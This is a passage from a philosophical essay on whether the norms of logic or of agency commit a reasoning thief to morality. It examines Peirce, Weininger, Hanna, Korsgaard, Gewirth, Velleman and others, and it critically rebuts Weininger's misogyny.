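Commitment is harder to establish from these arguments, because it depends on what Leech and Taschek add about accepting correction. The thief meets those conditions too, since he treated his hasty assumption that the house was empty as a mistake. But that was his only mistake, both by his own standards and by every norm discussed so far. None of these norms gives him a reason to care about the owner's fear for its own sake. To show that he has such a reason, a defender of the moral claim must find a further norm that binds the thief as a thinker, or show that the norms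 of logic and truth are themselves ethical.

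## Whether logic and ethics are two sides of one thing

Some philosophers have said that the norms of logic are themselves ethical. If so, the thief has been following the logical half of a rule and breaking the ethical half. These philosophers use similar slogans to make different claims. Logic and ethics might be the same thing under two names. Logic might depend on ethics but still be a separate subject, as navigation depends on astronomy. Or the two might merely resemble each other without being connected.

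For the argument to apply to the thief, logic has to depend on ethics, and the ethics has to include moral norms, since he already has aims and standards of his own. A resemblance between logic and ethics wouldn't be enough. Nor would it be enough for ethics to depend on logic, as it does because moral arguments have to be valid, since he can reason logically without being ethical.

### Logic as self-control

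The American logician Charles Sanders Peirce, who founded pragmatism, argued that logic depends on ethics. In his Harvard lectures of 1903 he said that calling an uncontrollable operation of thought unsound was as ridiculous as calling the growth of your hair immoral. In his view, we call an inference bad because the person who drew it could have held back and looked again. Reasoning is therefore a kind of conduct, and good reasoning is conduct under self-control. Self-control needs an aim, and Peirce called the study of aims ethics. Logic is the study of how to reason if one wants the truth, so it depends on ethics to explain why truth is worth wanting.

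Legg's *Logic, Ethics and the Ethics of Logic* quotes a 1905 letter in which Peirce accuses a book by the philosopher John Dewey of "intellectual licentiousness" and describes logical thought as "Moral, or Self-controlled, thought". Peirce's classification of the sciences rules out the idea that logic and ethics are identical, though the letter alone seems to suggest it. He ranked the sciences so that each draws its principles from those above it, and he put logic below ethics, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Sanders Peirce* explains.

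Peirce meant something unusual by ethics, though. Legg points out that he defined it as the science of aims and refused to define it as the science of right and wrong, because ethics itself has to develop and justify those concepts. A thief also has aims. In the 1903 lectures Peirce even said that the only moral evil is to have no ultimate aim, meaning one that a person could pursue consistently whatever happened. A man who burgled on impulse would fail that test, but one who organised his whole life around getting rich might pass. In his later work Peirce held that the highest good was the growth of "concrete reasonableness", which Legg connects with a community of people inquiring together. Burglary might be wrong by that standard, but someone could accept the argument about self-control without accepting the standard.

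*The Case for the Dependence of Logic on Ethics* (2026) defends Peirce and adds that, because there are rival logics, we have to choose between them, and the choice involves purposes and ideals. This is plausible, but the same is true of many choices. Sailors need a map that shows constant compass bearings as straight lines, and land registries need one that keeps areas in proportion. The choice of map depends on its purpose, but we wouldn't conclude that map-making rests on what we owe to others.

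Corcoran (1989) makes a gentler argument in *The Inseparability of Logic and Ethics*. He says logic is meant to cultivate objectivity, the habit of making up one's mind in accord with the facts, which he counts as a virtue alongside kindness and justice. The other virtues need it, since kindness without objectivity often turns into insulting paternalism. He also proposes a golden rule of proof: argue with others as you would have them argue with you. All this seems right, but the thief was already objective when he admitted that the neighbour had spoiled his plan. To persuade him, we would have to show that objectivity also needs kindness, and Corcoran's argument doesn't show that.

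### One card, drawn once

Peirce made an earlier and bolder argument, which does bring in other people, in *The Doctrine of Chances* (1878). He imagined a man who must draw one card from one of two packs. The first has 25 red cards and one black, and the second has 25 black and one red. A red card will send him to eternal bliss and a black one to everlasting woe, and he will never draw again. Peirce thought it would be folly to deny that the man should choose the mostly red pack, but found it hard to say why.

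It was hard because Peirce understood probability as a long-run frequency, and a single draw has no long run. On his view, an inference has a probability of 25/26 if inferences of that kind come out true 25 times in 26 in the long run. If the man chooses the red pack and draws the black card, he can tell himself that he acted reasonably, but Peirce thought this would only show that his reason was worthless. If he draws a red card, he has simply been lucky.

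Peirce argued that sensible policies may not give good results on average even over a whole life, because a life contains only finitely many risks. He gave the example of the martingale, in which a gambler starts with a $1 stake and doubles it after every loss, so that his first win recovers his losses and earns him $1 more. A gambler with $7 can cover stakes of $1, $2 and $4. On a fair coin, he has a seven in eight chance of gaining $1 and a one in eight chance of losing all $7. If he keeps playing, he will eventually lose three times in a row.

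Peirce concluded that every gambler and every insurance company must be ruined in the end, which is too strong. Someone who starts with $10 and bets $1 at a time on a coin that favours him by 60 to 40 has less than a 2 per cent chance of ever going broke. But Peirce needed only the weaker claim that nobody lives long enough to be certain of getting the average result.

The only way out Peirce saw was for the man to care about everyone's risks as well as his own. A finite group fails for the same reason a finite life does, so the community must include every being with whom we could ever exchange thoughts. A man who would not sacrifice his own soul to save the whole world is, Peirce wrote, "illogical in all his inferences, collectively". Peirce then softened this considerably. The man need not be capable of the sacrifice himself, as long as he recognises that such a hero would reason logically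 and regards his own inferences as valid so far as the hero would accept them. The man must also hope that the community will last beyond any date one could name.

If this worked, logic would need something close to a moral attitude. The standard reply is that the man can work out what to do without thinking of anyone else. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the usual rule of decision theory, which is to weigh each possible outcome by its probability. If bliss is worth b to him and woe is worth w, then:

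value of the red pack − value of the black pack = (25b + w)/26 − (b + 25w)/26 = 24(b − w)/26

This is positive whenever he prefers bliss to woe. (If eternal bliss is infinitely good the sums break down, but both packs offer the same two prizes, and the red pack still gives him the better chance of the one he wants.)

Peirce would have asked why a man with a single draw should weigh anything by its long-run frequency. He was still making this objection in 1903, in a lecture manuscript (FromThePage, *MS 472 (1903)*). He thought it a good argument to tell a lady afraid to board a steamer that only one passage in thousands seriously harms a passenger, but "a serious error of logic" to tell her that the doctrine of chances teaches what is wise in an individual case.

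Beebee and Papineau (1997), in *Probability as a Guide to Life*, have the best answer to this. Alma tosses a fair coin and covers it with her hand. The coin has landed, so in one sense the probability of heads is already either 0 or 1. But if she offers you a bet that wins you £2 on heads and loses you £1 on tails, you should take the probability to be one half and accept, because your expected gain is 50p. They conclude that the right probability to act on is the probability relative to what you know about the set-up. The man with the cards should therefore use 25/26, even though every card in the pack already has its colour. Beebee and Papineau say they have no explanation for why anyone should act on such probabilities, and take it as a primitive truth about looking after one's own interests.

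Putnam reaches much the same conclusion in *Rationality in Decision Theory and in Ethics*. He asks whether he would really choose the good pack out of altruism, and admits that, faced with the prospect of everlasting torture, he would be thinking mainly about that. He holds that our obligation to be reasonable is not a moral one, and that we can't derive it from what happens in the long run or from anyone's welfare.

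A further problem with Peirce's solution is that the man's draw has no effect on anyone else's. If he loves all mankind, he has a reason to hope that everyone in his position chooses the red pack, but he still needs a reason to choose it for his own single draw. The help comes from thinking about many draws at once, which a selfish man can do too. The thief could consider what would happen in the long run if an endless line of burglars relied on uncollected post, without wishing any householder well.

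Putnam instead uses the puzzle to answer the common complaint that nobody can prove a loyal person is better than a disloyal one. He replies that nobody can prove we should act on the probabilities either, yet we do so with a clear conscience. In both ethics and practical reasoning, justification eventually reaches principles we can't prove. This removes one excuse for trusting ethics less, but someone could still accept the unproven principles of one and reject those of the other.

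### Vouching for a conclusion

The Swedish logician Per Martin-Löf takes up another idea of Peirce's, that to assert something is to accept responsibility for it. In a Paris lecture, *Is Logic Part of Normative Ethics?* (2015), he argues that a speaker who makes an assertion takes on a duty, and that the hearer gains a right to trust it. An inference is valid, on his account, if a speaker can vouch for the conclusion because others have vouched for the premises. He also gives consistency an ethical basis. An obligation must be possible to fulfil, and anyone who asserted an absurdity would be obliged to produce a proof that cannot exist, so valid rules never lead to an absurdity. Martin-Löf concludes that logic either includes a part of ethics, which is the view he prefers, or depends on it from outside.

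This is a real argument for dependence, and it involves a duty to another person. But that duty arises because one person tells another something. Martin-Löf recalls Plato's description of thought as the soul's conversation with itself, in which the speaker and the hearer are the same. The thief abuses the neighbour's trust if he tells her that he has come to read the meter, but he vouches for nothing to anybody when he silently works out that she will be back to water the plants.

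### Weininger and the duty to oneself

The Viennese writer Otto Weininger tried to do without the second person altogether. In *Sex and Character* (1903), he wrote that logic and ethics are "fundamentally the same" and "no more than duty to oneself". The philosopher Robert Hanna, in *Rationality and Logic* (2006), takes this to mean that logic and morality are identical, and it's hard to read any other way.

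Weininger's argument starts from the law of identity, that A is A. He thought experience can't teach us this because everything we experience keeps changing. To judge that A is still A, a thinker has to hold the concept fixed while her impressions change, and she can do that only if she herself stays the same. So whoever affirms the law also affirms her own existence as a lasting self, a step Weininger credited to the philosopher J. G. Fichte. But nobody is such a self automatically. We forget, contradict ourselves and lie, and each time we fall short of the unity that logic presupposes. A person therefore owes it to herself to be truthful, and error and lying both violate this duty.

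Nearly every step of the argument is weak. Comparing A with A requires something that lasts as long as the comparison, which is much less than a permanent self. Even if there is a permanent self, it doesn't follow that I owe it anything. McGinn, in *Logic and Morality*, thinks that we do have moral duties to ourselves, because prudence means behaving well towards one's future self. But that duty concerns the future self's welfare, which a comforting falsehood might serve. Nor are two duties the same because they are owed to the same person, since I may owe my landlord both rent and an apology. The thief is also honest with himself, so a duty to be honest with oneself would not rule out his theft.

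Weininger used the thesis to argue that women had no logic, no morality and no soul. He said that woman cannot hold a concept fixed and has no continuous memory, so the law of identity means nothing to her and she has no self. He described her as amoral rather than immoral, because she had no moral standard to violate. He said he was writing about ideal types, and thought every real person mixed male and female elements. But he also wrote that the most degraded man stands immeasurably above the best woman, which weakens that defence.

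Weininger's premise about concepts and memory came from prejudice, and he had no real evidence for it. (Emmy Noether, who became one of the great algebraists, went to Göttingen to study mathematics in the year his book came out.) A person could hold that logic and ethics are one without drawing any conclusion about women. But the thesis helped Weininger reach his. Because he tied logic, morality and selfhood together, he could go from the false belief that women reason badly to the conclusion that they lacked all three. He could also discount the evidence against him by explaining women's apparent morality as something they had taken over from men.

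### Wittgenstein's two conditions of the world

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote in a notebook in July 1916 that ethics "must be a condition of the world, like logic". In the *Tractatus*, which he finished two years later, he called both transcendental. He thought logic isn't one of the facts, because any statement of fact presupposes it. He thought value isn't one of the facts either, and said in a 1929 lecture that a complete description of a murder would contain no ethical proposition, and that the murder would be on the same level as the falling of a stone. He thought ethics concerns the will's attitude to the world as a whole, and the *Tractatus* compares the difference between good and bad willing to the difference between a happy man's world and an unhappy man's.

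This is only a limited likeness between logic and ethics. According to the *Tractatus*, illogical thought is impossible, so nobody can have a duty to avoid it. People can, however, live badly. So for Wittgenstein, unlike Weininger, logic can't be a duty to oneself. His ethics also contains no rule about other people's houses.

Still, readers often trace the pairing of logic and ethics to Weininger. Hanna, who thinks that reading Weininger may have influenced Wittgenstein decisively, retells Bertrand Russell's story of the young Wittgenstein pacing Russell's room at midnight in agitated silence. When Russell asked whether he was thinking about logic or about his sins, he answered "Both". The firmest evidence of Weininger's influence dates from 1931, when Wittgenstein put him on a short list of people who had influenced him. That year he also wrote to G. E. Moore that Weininger's greatness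 lay in an enormous mistake, and that the whole book would express an important truth with a negation sign in front of it. The influence is well documented, but neither document connects it with the 1916 remark. Schopenhauer is on the same list, and he is at least as likely a source for talk about the will and the world.

### Piaget and the marble players

In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget called logic the morality of thought and morality the logic of action. He based this on watching how children learn rules. He asked Swiss boys to teach him marbles, then asked where the rules came from and whether anyone could change them.

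The youngest boys Piaget studied played side by side, each in his own way, and could all win at once. Yet they said that the rules came from their fathers or from God and that nobody could change them. By about ten, boys played by shared rules and thought they could change a rule if everyone agreed. Piaget saw two kinds of morality here, one based on respect for adults and the other on respect between equals.

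He thought that children learn logic the same way they learn fair play, from their equals. A small child happily contradicts himself because no other child has asked him to explain. If an adult corrects him, he may just repeat what the adult said. Other children want reasons, and in arguing with them he learns to be consistent and to see things from their side.

Piaget's account concerns the origin of the two sets of norms, and two things with a common origin can still exist without each other. His interviews also can't settle the causal question, because ten-year-olds have argued with their friends more than five-year-olds have but are also older. Even if he was right, the respect he describes is between players. Boys who follow the rules among themselves may still take a little brother's marbles, and our thief might divide the takings fairly with a partner.

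### Hanna's imperatives for reasoning

Kant distinguished hypothetical imperatives, which apply only if you want a certain thing, from categorical ones, which apply whatever you want. "Leave now if you want to catch the train" is hypothetical. Kant thought moral commands were categorical, and Hanna argues that the commands of logic are too. He made this argument at length in 2006 and repeated it almost unchanged in *Logic, Morality, and Politics* in January 2026.

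Since logicians have invented many rival systems, Hanna first has to say which logic he means. The usual law of non-contradiction says that no statement is both true and false. Some logicians reject it because they think a sentence such as "this sentence is false" is both. Hanna instead uses a minimal law that those logicians can accept, which says that not every statement is both true and false. He places it in what he calls the protologic, an innate stock of principles that people use to build any logical system. His argument then has ten steps.

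1. Something is normative if and only if people can cite it as a reason for a belief or action, or it is intrinsic to such a reason.
2. Whenever we justify a belief or action by inference, our premises entail a statement that describes it.
3. Anyone who understands this entailment has some concept of logical consequence.
4. Every logical system presupposes the protologic.
5. So the protologic is intrinsic to every justification by inference.
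6. So the protologic is normative.
7. It doesn't depend on contingent facts, including facts about human interests.
8. So it is categorically normative.
9. It is intrinsic to all human reasoning.
10. So it is categorically normative for human reasoning.

The second step overstates what justification requires. Dark windows and uncollected post justified the thief in thinking that the owner was probably away, even though they didn't entail that she was. Hanna could repair the step by having the premises entail only that the owner is probably away.

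Hanna's inference from independence of human interests to categorical authority is harder to repair, because a fact can be independent of our interests even if its authority over us depends on them. For example, 7 plus 5 is 12 whatever anybody wants, and that fact gives a shopkeeper a reason to charge £12 for two items priced at £7 and £5. By Hanna's reasoning, arithmetic would be categorically normative too. But the shopkeeper's reason to charge the correct sum still seems to depend on wanting to be paid, or on being honest.

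The minimal law also requires very little. Someone who believes both that the shop is open and that it isn't has broken the usual law, but she obeys the minimal one unless she believes every other claim along with its denial. Hanna accepts that people probably obey the protologic perfectly whenever they reason, which makes it awkward to call the protologic a norm if a norm has to be something we can break.

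He thinks people can reject the protologic, but only by giving up reasoning. In the 2026 essay he calls this rejection logical nihilism and accuses Donald Trump of it. He also says that true nihilists could not have beliefs and would lose the capacity for intentional action. Trump is not a nihilist by that standard, because winning two presidential elections requires intentional action, and even a politician who said whatever suited him would have to work out what that was.

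### Carnap's tolerance and Foot's etiquette

Hanna's main opponent on logic is Rudolf Carnap, who wrote in 1934 that "in logic there are no morals". Carnap was tired of philosophers who prohibited one form of reasoning or another. He proposed that everyone should be free to build a logic as they liked, provided they stated its rules clearly.

Hanna replies with an argument from W. V. Quine that resembles the earlier puzzle about adopting a basic rule. Applying a general convention to a particular case already requires logic, so some logic has to come before any convention. This shows that we can't choose all of our logic, but not that logic has moral content.

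Hanna's position is also nearly as tolerant as Carnap's. Gila Sher observes in her 2007 review of *Rationality and Logic* that any system that meets the minimal requirements seems to be acceptable.

Philippa Foot is the opponent on the ethics side. Her 1972 paper "Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives" compares morality with etiquette. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to people who find it silly, but it doesn't follow that they have any reason to obey it. Foot thought that moral rules might likewise apply to someone who didn't care about their point without giving that person a reason to obey them.

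According to Hanna, Foot can't state her view without a categorical imperative. Once her rule extends to everybody, it has this form, in which Γ stands for some set of human interests:

Everyone ought (if Γ, then to do A).

He thinks the categorical imperative has come back, because the "ought" at the front has no condition on it. But let Γ be caring about other people's security, and let A be leaving their houses alone. The thief doesn't care about other people's security, so the condition is false of him, and he can burgle their houses without violating the command. This is very close to what Foot was saying.

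Hanna also quotes a footnote that Philippa Foot added in 1977 about Kant's thought that nobody can escape morality by not caring about it. Foot calls this perhaps his most compelling argument against the hypothetical imperative, and says it "may make Kantians of us all". Hanna treats the footnote as practically an admission. Foot does concede a good deal, but by writing "perhaps" and "may" she stops short of accepting the argument.

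### From inescapable to owed

If the ten steps succeed, they show that nobody who reasons can escape the protologic. In the 2026 essay, Hanna also claims that the protologic is "normatively grounded in human dignity", meaning the absolute worth he ascribes to every human person, and that we have a moral obligation to care about logic. But none of the ten steps mentions dignity. Hanna adopts it as a background doctrine on the first page, and two pages later he asserts that it grounds the protologic.

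He comes closest to an argument when he discusses the logical nihilist. He says that someone who really gave up logic would lose the capacity to think and choose, and with it her personhood and dignity. He compares her to a person who decides to be reduced to the mental level of a happy infant or a cat. He may be right that this would be a terrible choice, but that would show only that dignity requires logic. He still needs to show the thief that logic requires respect for dignity.

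The thief can accept much of this. On Hanna's view, he and the owner both have dignity because they both reason. But to conclude that he should leave her house alone, he needs the further premise that everyone must respect whoever has dignity. That premise is the moral theory Hanna started with. A thief who rejects it hasn't said that every statement is both true and false, and he can go on drawing inferences exactly as before.

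Sher suggests that logic has authority at least partly because its laws are true, which is much the same reason we ought to accept the laws of physics. If this simpler account is enough, we don't need dignity to explain logic's authority.

In 2006 Hanna himself rejected Weininger's view that logic and ethics are identical, and claimed only that they partly overlap and have a similar structure. He granted that wrongdoing isn't usually connected with bad reasoning. We blame people for sins and fallacies alike only if they could have done better. Nobody deserves blame, for example, for failing to follow "The dog the stick the fire burned beat bit the cat", although the sentence is grammatical. The comparison is good, but it also applies to games, where we blame a goalkeeper for letting in easy shots but not impossible ones.

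### One principle for thought and action

Hanna turns to Onora O'Neill for a closer link between logic and ethics. In *Constructions of Reason* (1989), O'Neill calls Kant's categorical imperative the supreme principle of all reasoning, in thought as well as in action. It requires us to think and act only on principles that can hold for everyone. It screens out principles that fail this test, but it doesn't work out what to believe or do, as an algorithm would. If O'Neill is right, logic and morality are two applications of a single requirement, which is the most plausible version of the idea that they are two sides of one thing.

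She defends this by arguing that reason gets no authority from outside itself. If I rely on a principle that other people couldn't follow, I have given them an order or a noise rather than a reason. So anyone who claims to be reasoning has to use principles that others could follow.

The difficulty is that "can hold for all" seems to mean different things for thought and for action. A line of thought can hold for all if anyone could follow it. The neighbour could follow the thief's inference from the uncollected post, and the detective on the case will follow his whole plan. A principle of action has to meet the stricter test that everyone could act on it together. If everyone took whatever they could safely take, nobody, including the thief, could count on keeping anything. So his principle fails as a principle of action, even though others could follow every thought in it.

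O'Neill could answer that the owner can't share the thief's principle, because it depends on her having no say in what happens to her. That is a fair objection to what he does to her, but not to how he worked out that she was away. Korsgaard also relies on the categorical imperative, but she at least starts from what it takes to act, and the thief goes wrong in how he acts.

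## Whether acting at all commits an agent to morality

Even if the thief reasons well and goes wrong only in what he does, acting might itself commit him to morality. Constitutivists look for this commitment in what it is to act. Nobody can opt out of acting, because deciding to do nothing is still a decision. Three philosophers have developed the idea in detail. Christine Korsgaard concludes that every agent must respect every other, and Alan Gewirth concludes that every agent must grant every other certain rights. David Velleman concludes only that acting pushes us towards morality.

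### Korsgaard on being one agent

Korsgaard gives her fullest version of the argument in *Self-Constitution* (2009), which Garnett (2011) examines closely in *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency*.

1. To act is to make yourself the cause of some end. If a force inside you produces the movement, as in a sneeze, you haven't acted.
2. People can step back from their desires and ask which to act on. To choose between desires, instead of watching them fight it out, a person needs a principle that she regards as her own.
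3. A principle covers all relevantly similar cases, so acting on one means treating it as a law. Someone with no principle is a "mere heap" of impulses, with nobody there to act.
4. So every agent must act only on principles she can will as laws.
5. The reasons these laws provide are public, which means that they have force for everybody and not just for the person acting.
6. So every agent must act only on principles that everyone could act on together, and must treat other people's reasons as reasons.

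In her 1990s lectures *The Sources of Normativity*, Korsgaard uses an example from Plato to explain what makes a principle fit to be a law. You are looking after someone's weapon and he wants it back. "I will keep it because I want it" is a bad principle, and "I will keep it because you have gone mad and may hurt someone" is a good one. The act is the same in both, but the principles differ in how the act and its purpose fit together, and Korsgaard thinks that only the second combination could be a law.

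But step 4 alone doesn't rule out the first principle. In another of her examples, you and I want the same object, and I think I have a reason to shoot you to get it. To be consistent, I have to grant that you have an equally good reason to shoot me. I can grant this without contradiction, conclude that we are at war, and try to shoot first. Similarly, the thief can admit that the owner has good reason to buy a guard dog.

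Garnett doubts that the argument even reaches step 4. He borrows a case from Harry Frankfurt, in which a mother decides that she has most reason to give her child up for adoption. When the papers are in front of her, she can't do it, and she sides with her wish to keep the child. She acts on no principle, and she needn't think that other mothers should do the same, or that she should do it again with another child. But it would be very odd to say that nobody acted. This is a good objection to step 3, but it doesn't help the thief, who already has a principle: take whatever you can safely take. Whether the argument commits him to morality depends on step 5, which is also its weakest step.

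### Private reasons

In Korsgaard's earlier lectures, her argument about other people starts from value. Following Kant, she argues that things matter because they matter to us, so anyone who cares about anything must take herself to matter. That conclusion needs more support, since thirst makes a glass of water worth having without being worth having itself. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (2025) suggests a possible answer. It reads Korsgaard as holding that what makes an autonomous choice good is part of the choice itself, so choice wouldn't merely cause value, as thirst does.

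But even if I must value my own humanity, it doesn't follow that I must value yours. Korsgaard accepts this, and writes that we can still be permanently at odds when I admit, for the sake of consistency, that your humanity matters to you as mine does to me. She therefore tries to show that there are no private reasons, meaning reasons with force only for the person who has them.

Korsgaard models her argument on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. If you use the sign "S" for a sensation that nobody else could ever identify, and you can identify it only by feeling inclined to say "S", then you can never use the sign wrongly, because whatever seems right to you is right. But no use of a sign can be right unless some use could be wrong, so "S" has no meaning. Korsgaard argues that reasons work in the same way. Calling something a reason means saying that one should act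 on it, and this requires a lawgiver and a subject who could disobey. They can be two sides of one person, but whatever binds you in this way must be able to bind someone else.

According to Gert (2012), in *Korsgaard's Private-Reasons Argument*, Korsgaard begins with reasons that depend on the agent's own identity and needs Wittgenstein's private language argument to turn them into agent-neutral reasons, which are reasons for anyone. But by her own account, that argument rules out only a language I could never communicate, not a personal one. The parallel conclusion about reasons is only that I could always explain mine to you. If we are playing chess and I see why you want my queen, your reason is as public as any reason could be, but I feel no obligation to give you the queen.

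Korsgaard also has a more down-to-earth argument. Suppose you are tormenting a stranger, who asks how you would like it if someone did that to you. She says you would resent it as well as dislike it. You would think your tormentor was obliged to stop, just because you are a person and you object. But the stranger is also a person who objects, so you are obliged to stop. An egoist might answer that people merely tend to give in to pressure. Korsgaard replies that you can't hear the stranger's words as mere noise, and that by hearing them as words, you have already admitted that each of you is someone.

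This argument works against anyone who feels resentment, and most actual burglars would be indignant to come home and find their televisions gone. It doesn't work against a man who would be sorry to lose his television and buy a better lock, but think no worse of the burglar. He can understand the question, and know that a person is asking it, without believing that other people owe it to him to stop stealing from him.

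Korsgaard also describes a student and a teacher who agree to meet at three o'clock the next day. She finds it natural to say that they reason together and reach one decision, and unnatural to say that each consults private reasons and then announces the result. If people can share meanings, she asks, why can't they share reasons? They clearly can, but the derivation requires the much stronger claim that they must. The example doesn't establish that claim, since people haggling over a used car also reach a single decision while each tries to get the better of the other.

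In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard makes another attempt to show that reasons are public, this time starting from a single person's life. She uses Derek Parfit's example of a young Russian nobleman, a socialist, who plans to give his estates to the peasants when he inherits them. He expects to grow conservative with age, so he signs a contract now that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he begs. Korsgaard says that he is at war with himself because he treats his later reasons as obstacles. To be one agent over time, he would have to give his future self's reasons force in the present. He would then be treating reasons as public, at least between his earlier and later selves.

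That is still far from showing that an agent must respect strangers. Korsgaard argues that the nobleman can't decide in advance to share reasons only with himself, because his choices are still settling who he is. In *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, Walden (2018) replies with an example about homesteaders on the prairie. When a neighbour proposes that they build together, one homesteader says he would rather work on his own house. His answer makes sense even though his house is barely begun and its boundaries aren't fixed. Walden adds that a blurred boundary is still a boundary, just as some people aren't bald even though no exact number of hairs separates them from those who are.

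Walden traces the trouble to Korsgaard's starting point, which is that an agent is someone who makes a difference in the world that is their own. One can do that alone, by shaving or making a cup of tea. If other people play no part in what agency is, it's hard to see how an analysis of agency could lead to them.

### Gewirth on what every agent needs

Gewirth set out his derivation in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He wanted to start from judgments that every agent must make, whatever the agent cares about. The steps below follow the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*.

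1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good, in the sense of worth pursuing.
2. I can't successfully pursue any purpose without freedom and well-being, so I must have them.
3. So other people should not take them from me.
4. So I have a right to them.
5. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes, so every agent has it.

The first step of Gewirth's argument assumes nothing moral. The encyclopedia illustrates it with a burglar who thinks other people's possessions are worth stealing. Gewirth counts as part of well-being whatever keeps a person's ability to act from shrinking, and this includes not being robbed. If the argument works through to its last step, the burglar contradicts himself whenever he steals.

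The move from step 2 to step 3 is the weakest. Suppose two people are in the sea after a shipwreck, with a plank that will hold only one of them. Each needs the plank to live, and so to pursue any purpose at all, and each will fight for it. But neither has to think the other does wrong by fighting back, or that "I must have this" gives the other a reason to let go.

Gewirth's defence is that an agent who claimed no right would be accepting that others may leave him without freedom and well-being, which no agent can accept. But the swimmer will do everything he can to keep the plank, and in that sense doesn't accept losing it, while he may still accept losing it in the sense of thinking that no rule forbids the other man to take it. The claim that no agent can accept such a loss is plausible in the first sense, but Gewirth's argument needs it to be true in the second.

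Gewirth says that the right at step 4 is only prudential, meaning that the agent claims it for the sake of his own interests. In *Can Utilitarianism Justify Any Moral Rights?*, Gewirth explains that it becomes moral only when the agent has to grant the same right to everyone. This leads to a dilemma. If "you should not take my plank" means only that my survival depends on it, then generalising gives "everyone's survival depends on such things", which the thief will accept. If it means that you have a reason to leave my plank alone, then morality came in at step 3, before any generalising, and we still need an argument for it. Korsgaard and Bernard Williams criticise Gewirth on much the same grounds.

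Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, replies that Gewirth never assumed that reasons are private, and that Korsgaard's appeal to Wittgenstein is misdirected and unnecessary. He may be right about both, but the difficulty with the plank doesn't depend on what Gewirth assumed. Gewirth has to show that a swimmer who treats reasons as private contradicts himself, and the contradiction is hard to find.

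The last step is stronger than it looks. A conceited thief might say that he has a right to freedom because he is so clever, and that his duller victims have none. Gewirth can ask whether the thief would give up that claim if an injury made him less clever. He would still have purposes and need freedom to pursue them, so by step 2 he would still have to make the claim, which shows that it never depended on his cleverness.

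In *Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights*, Per Bauhn (2024) asks why a thief whose present purpose requires a crowbar and a dark night should claim what agents in general need, a question earlier critics mostly passed over. Bauhn argues that prudence makes an agent identify with the role of a generic agent, and that this also gives him reason to recognise everyone's rights. The first claim seems right. The thief doesn't know what he will want in ten years, so it would be rash to look after his crowbar and neglect his health. But he can provide for his own future wants without caring about anyone else's.

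Gewirth concludes that every agent must, to be consistent, hold that agents have rights. He doesn't claim that agents do have rights, and his argument wouldn't show that even if it worked. His conclusion is close to what we are looking for, since we are asking what the thief is committed to. It falls a little short because, until the thief sees the contradiction, he can be assessed by this norm but isn't committed to it.

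### Velleman's push

Velleman's *How We Get Along* (2009) begins with someone who sobs uncontrollably, then gets hold of herself and has a good cry. Replying to critics in Clark, Schapiro and colleagues (2014), *Symposium on How We Get Along*, Velleman explains that at first her grief simply poured out. Her crying becomes an action when she also sees that it makes sense, given what she is crying about, and carries on partly guided by that thought.

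He uses "makes sense" to mean that she can explain her crying to herself by her own motives, habits and character, not that crying is appropriate. She doesn't cry in order to understand herself. Self-understanding is more like efficiency, which people can pursue only while pursuing something else. His derivation goes roughly like this.

1. Behaviour counts as action only if it aims at making sense to the agent.
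2. So making sense is a standard for every action.
3. People make better sense to themselves if their values fit together, and if they share values and routines with those they deal with.
4. Shared routines work better when people understand one another, and worse when they deceive one another.
5. So, in the very long run, the aim of making sense pushes people towards ways of life that look recognisably moral.

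Philip Clark objects to the second step. Everyone who looks for something aims to find it, but there is no one thing they all aim to find. Similarly, a man making shrimp Alfredo may aim to understand what he is doing with the shrimp without having a general aim of making sense. Velleman replies that the man first had to choose between cooking and doing something else, and chose whichever made more sense. An aim confined to shrimp could not have guided that choice. This is a good reply, but it doesn't answer Clark's other point, that even if all agents share the aim, what makes sense for each of them may always depend on what that person happens to want.

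For this reason the move from step 4 to step 5 is the weakest. In a village with a strict hierarchy that everybody knows, people may understand themselves and their neighbours perfectly even if those at the bottom are miserable. Walden suspects that closed and exclusive groups would serve self-understanding better than open ones. The thief knows what he is and why he steals, and he would be baffled to find himself posting the jewellery back to its owner. He does have to keep track of his lies to the neighbour, and perhaps to his mother, which puts some pressure on him to live honestly. He might find his life easier to understand if he were honest, but he might also find it easier if he lived among other thieves.

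In *How We Get Along*, Velleman argues that practical reasoning supports morality but doesn't guarantee it, and he calls such reasoning "pro-moral". Because this claim is modest, he doesn't have to prove that reasons are public or that needs create rights. A wicked action that makes perfect sense is also consistent with his view.

Walden points out that Velleman also concedes a lot. Had human psychology developed differently, the push toward morality might have been weaker or gone another way. It doesn't protect people who play no part in our shared routines. And whatever reason the thief has to leave the house alone concerns his own self-understanding, so he owes the owner nothing and at best has a reason to behave as if he did. Walden reports that Velleman has since retreated even from this position, because he came to think that agency varies too much between societies.

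### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch raised an objection in 2006 that applies to any attempt to derive norms from agency. The rules of chess bind me only if I have a reason to play chess, and the rules can't provide that reason. Suppose Korsgaard has shown that nobody can act without aiming to be a unified agent. Enoch imagines someone who answers that he is "perfectly happy being a shmagent", a being much like an agent but without that aim. To persuade him, we would need a reason to be an agent, and that reason could not come from agency.

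In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it has the widest jurisdiction, since playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to take it up again are all exercises of agency. Second, it is closed under reflection. A player can stop playing chess to think about whether it is worthwhile, but thinking about whether agency is worthwhile is itself an exercise of agency, because weighing reasons is what agents do. Even a person considering suicide is asking what she has most reason to do. Velleman makes the same point about closure.

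There could be creatures with no concern for the norms of agency. But Ferrero says that such a creature isn't asking us anything, and that if it happened to make the sounds of the shmagent's speech, it would be no more of a challenge than a trained parrot. Enoch also suggested that one might take part in agency under protest, as a bored player goes through the motions of chess. Ferrero answers that although a person can pretend to play chess without playing it, pretending to act is itself something one does on purpose, and is therefore acting.

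Enoch had already complained that this sort of argument shows the sceptic to be impossible without showing that he is wrong. *Shmagency revisited* (2011) argues that being unable to leave a game is different from having a reason to care about its aims. Someone forced to play chess at gunpoint can't leave the game, but he may still have no reason of his own to want checkmate. Ferrero would reply that nobody can think about agency from outside it, as the captive can with chess. That's true, but it shows only that we can't ask Enoch's question from a neutral position. An agent can still ask it about herself and want an answer.

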